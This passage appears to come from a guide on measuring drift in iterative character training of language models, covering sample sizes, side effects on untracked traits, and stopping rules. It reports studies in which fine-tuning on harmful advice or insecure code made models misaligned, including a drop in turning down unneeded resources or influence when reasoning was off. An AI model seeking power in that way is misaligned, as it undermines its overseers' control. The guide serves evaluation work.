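| 10 | 7,300 | 730 |
| 50 | 22,500 | 450 |

A comparison needs at least about 380 distinct prompts, however many times each one is repeated. A reworded prompt doesn't count as a distinct one. In Kaplan's tests, correlation between paraphrases of the same question raised the variance of a comparison by up to three times.

Giving both models the same prompts recovers some of the lost precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each question and then averaging, because variation that both models share cancels out. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to paired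 comparisons than the choice of questions does, so it is often worth collecting repeated answers. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired and grouped data.

These formulas compare two finished models and don't account for differences between training runs, which were large in the replications by Roe and colleagues. If the tic's final rate varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, detecting a one-point difference between two loops takes about 17 runs of each, however many answers the developer collects. A three-point difference takes about four runs of each.

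Twelve loops with four runs of ten rounds each already add up to 480 rounds of training. A developer can reduce this by running the baseline first and stopping there if drift doesn't grow. If it does, the developer can run the loop with all the controls next, and test them separately only if the full set works or removes too much of the persona's character.

A small difference can also come from the server running the model. Kaplan's measurements of one unchanged model varied by up to about three points between servers, so the developer should test all the final models on the same one. When a comparison shows no change, the developer should report how large a change the test could have missed.

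### Changes in traits nobody was tracking

A loop can preserve every trait on the developer's list and still change something else. The best evidence on this comes from *Side Effects of Character Training*, which scored each of 11 character-trained Qwen models on all 11 constitutions. The circulating copy is anonymous and marked as under review, but the paper now appears on the website of ICML, a major machine learning conference.

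Besides linking sarcasm to misalignment, the study found that goodness was unusually fragile. Training on the goodness constitution raised the goodness score by only 15 Elo points, and training on any of the other ten constitutions, even the loving one, lowered it. The researchers suggest that Qwen's earlier training had already brought it close to its best on this trait, so almost any further change lowered the score.

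A developer can't find these side effects by prompting the original model with the constitution. When the researchers did that, sarcasm was no longer associated with misalignment, because the judges saw the prompted sarcasm as an obvious performance.

The study's main comparison used models that had finished DPO but had not yet trained on their own writing. It therefore measures the side effects of learning from a teacher's answers, but not whether rounds of training on self-generated data would increase them. The comparison also used only one base model, so side effects may differ in others.

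Developers running a character loop should score each round on a few constitutions they aren't training for. At least one should describe something the original model already does well, since such traits may decline the most.

### When to stop

The developer should write the stopping rules before the first round. If each round's check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten rounds is about 40%. Repeating a test with fresh prompts before acting on a worrying result removes most false alarms.

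The limits are a matter of judgment. It might be reasonable to go back a round if a tic reaches twice its rate in the approved batch, or if an intended trait falls more than five points below its approved level. The loop should also end if the intended traits have not improved for three rounds, because further rounds then add risk without benefit.

Some failures can occur while the main scores still look acceptable.

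| Sign | How to check for it | Likely problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter sentences | Track average sentence length in every round | Preference training is wearing down the prose, even if a judge still rates it as coherent |
| Substitute phrases | Compare phrase rates with those in the first batch | Thinning has removed the words but not the habit |
| A trait confined to some contexts | Compare its rate across kinds of prompts and settings | The model has learned when to show the trait |
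| Contradictory self-descriptions | Ask the model the same questions about itself many times | The training data contains incompatible accounts |

Drift that appears only in some settings is the hardest of these problems to notice. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on data in which 75% of the medical advice was harmful. The test measured how often the model turned down chances to gain resources or influence it didn't need. With reasoning on, it turned them down about as often as a model trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it turned them down 30 percentage points less often. Developers should test both settings, since many users will turn reasoning off to save time or money.

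Intended traits can also fade outside chat. *character trained models can struggle to generalise* reports that a trained character held up in conversation but weakened when the same model acted as an agent using tools. Averages can also hide differences between questions. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat and found that average misalignment under a coding prompt rose steadily with the share of insecure code. On some questions, though, misalignment peaked at a middling share and then fell, and this pattern held when they trained six models for each key mixture.

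Self-descriptions are useful for finding contradictions but are weak evidence about behavior. As Kaplan notes, a model's account of itself comes from the same weights that may have changed. A model that describes itself as warm in every sample may no longer be warm with users, so the developer has to measure both its self-descriptions and its behavior.

When a rule requires going back, the developer should return to the last acceptable round, look for the cause in the data that followed it, and change one thing before running the round again. Adding three new controls at once might solve the problem, but the developer wouldn't know which to keep.
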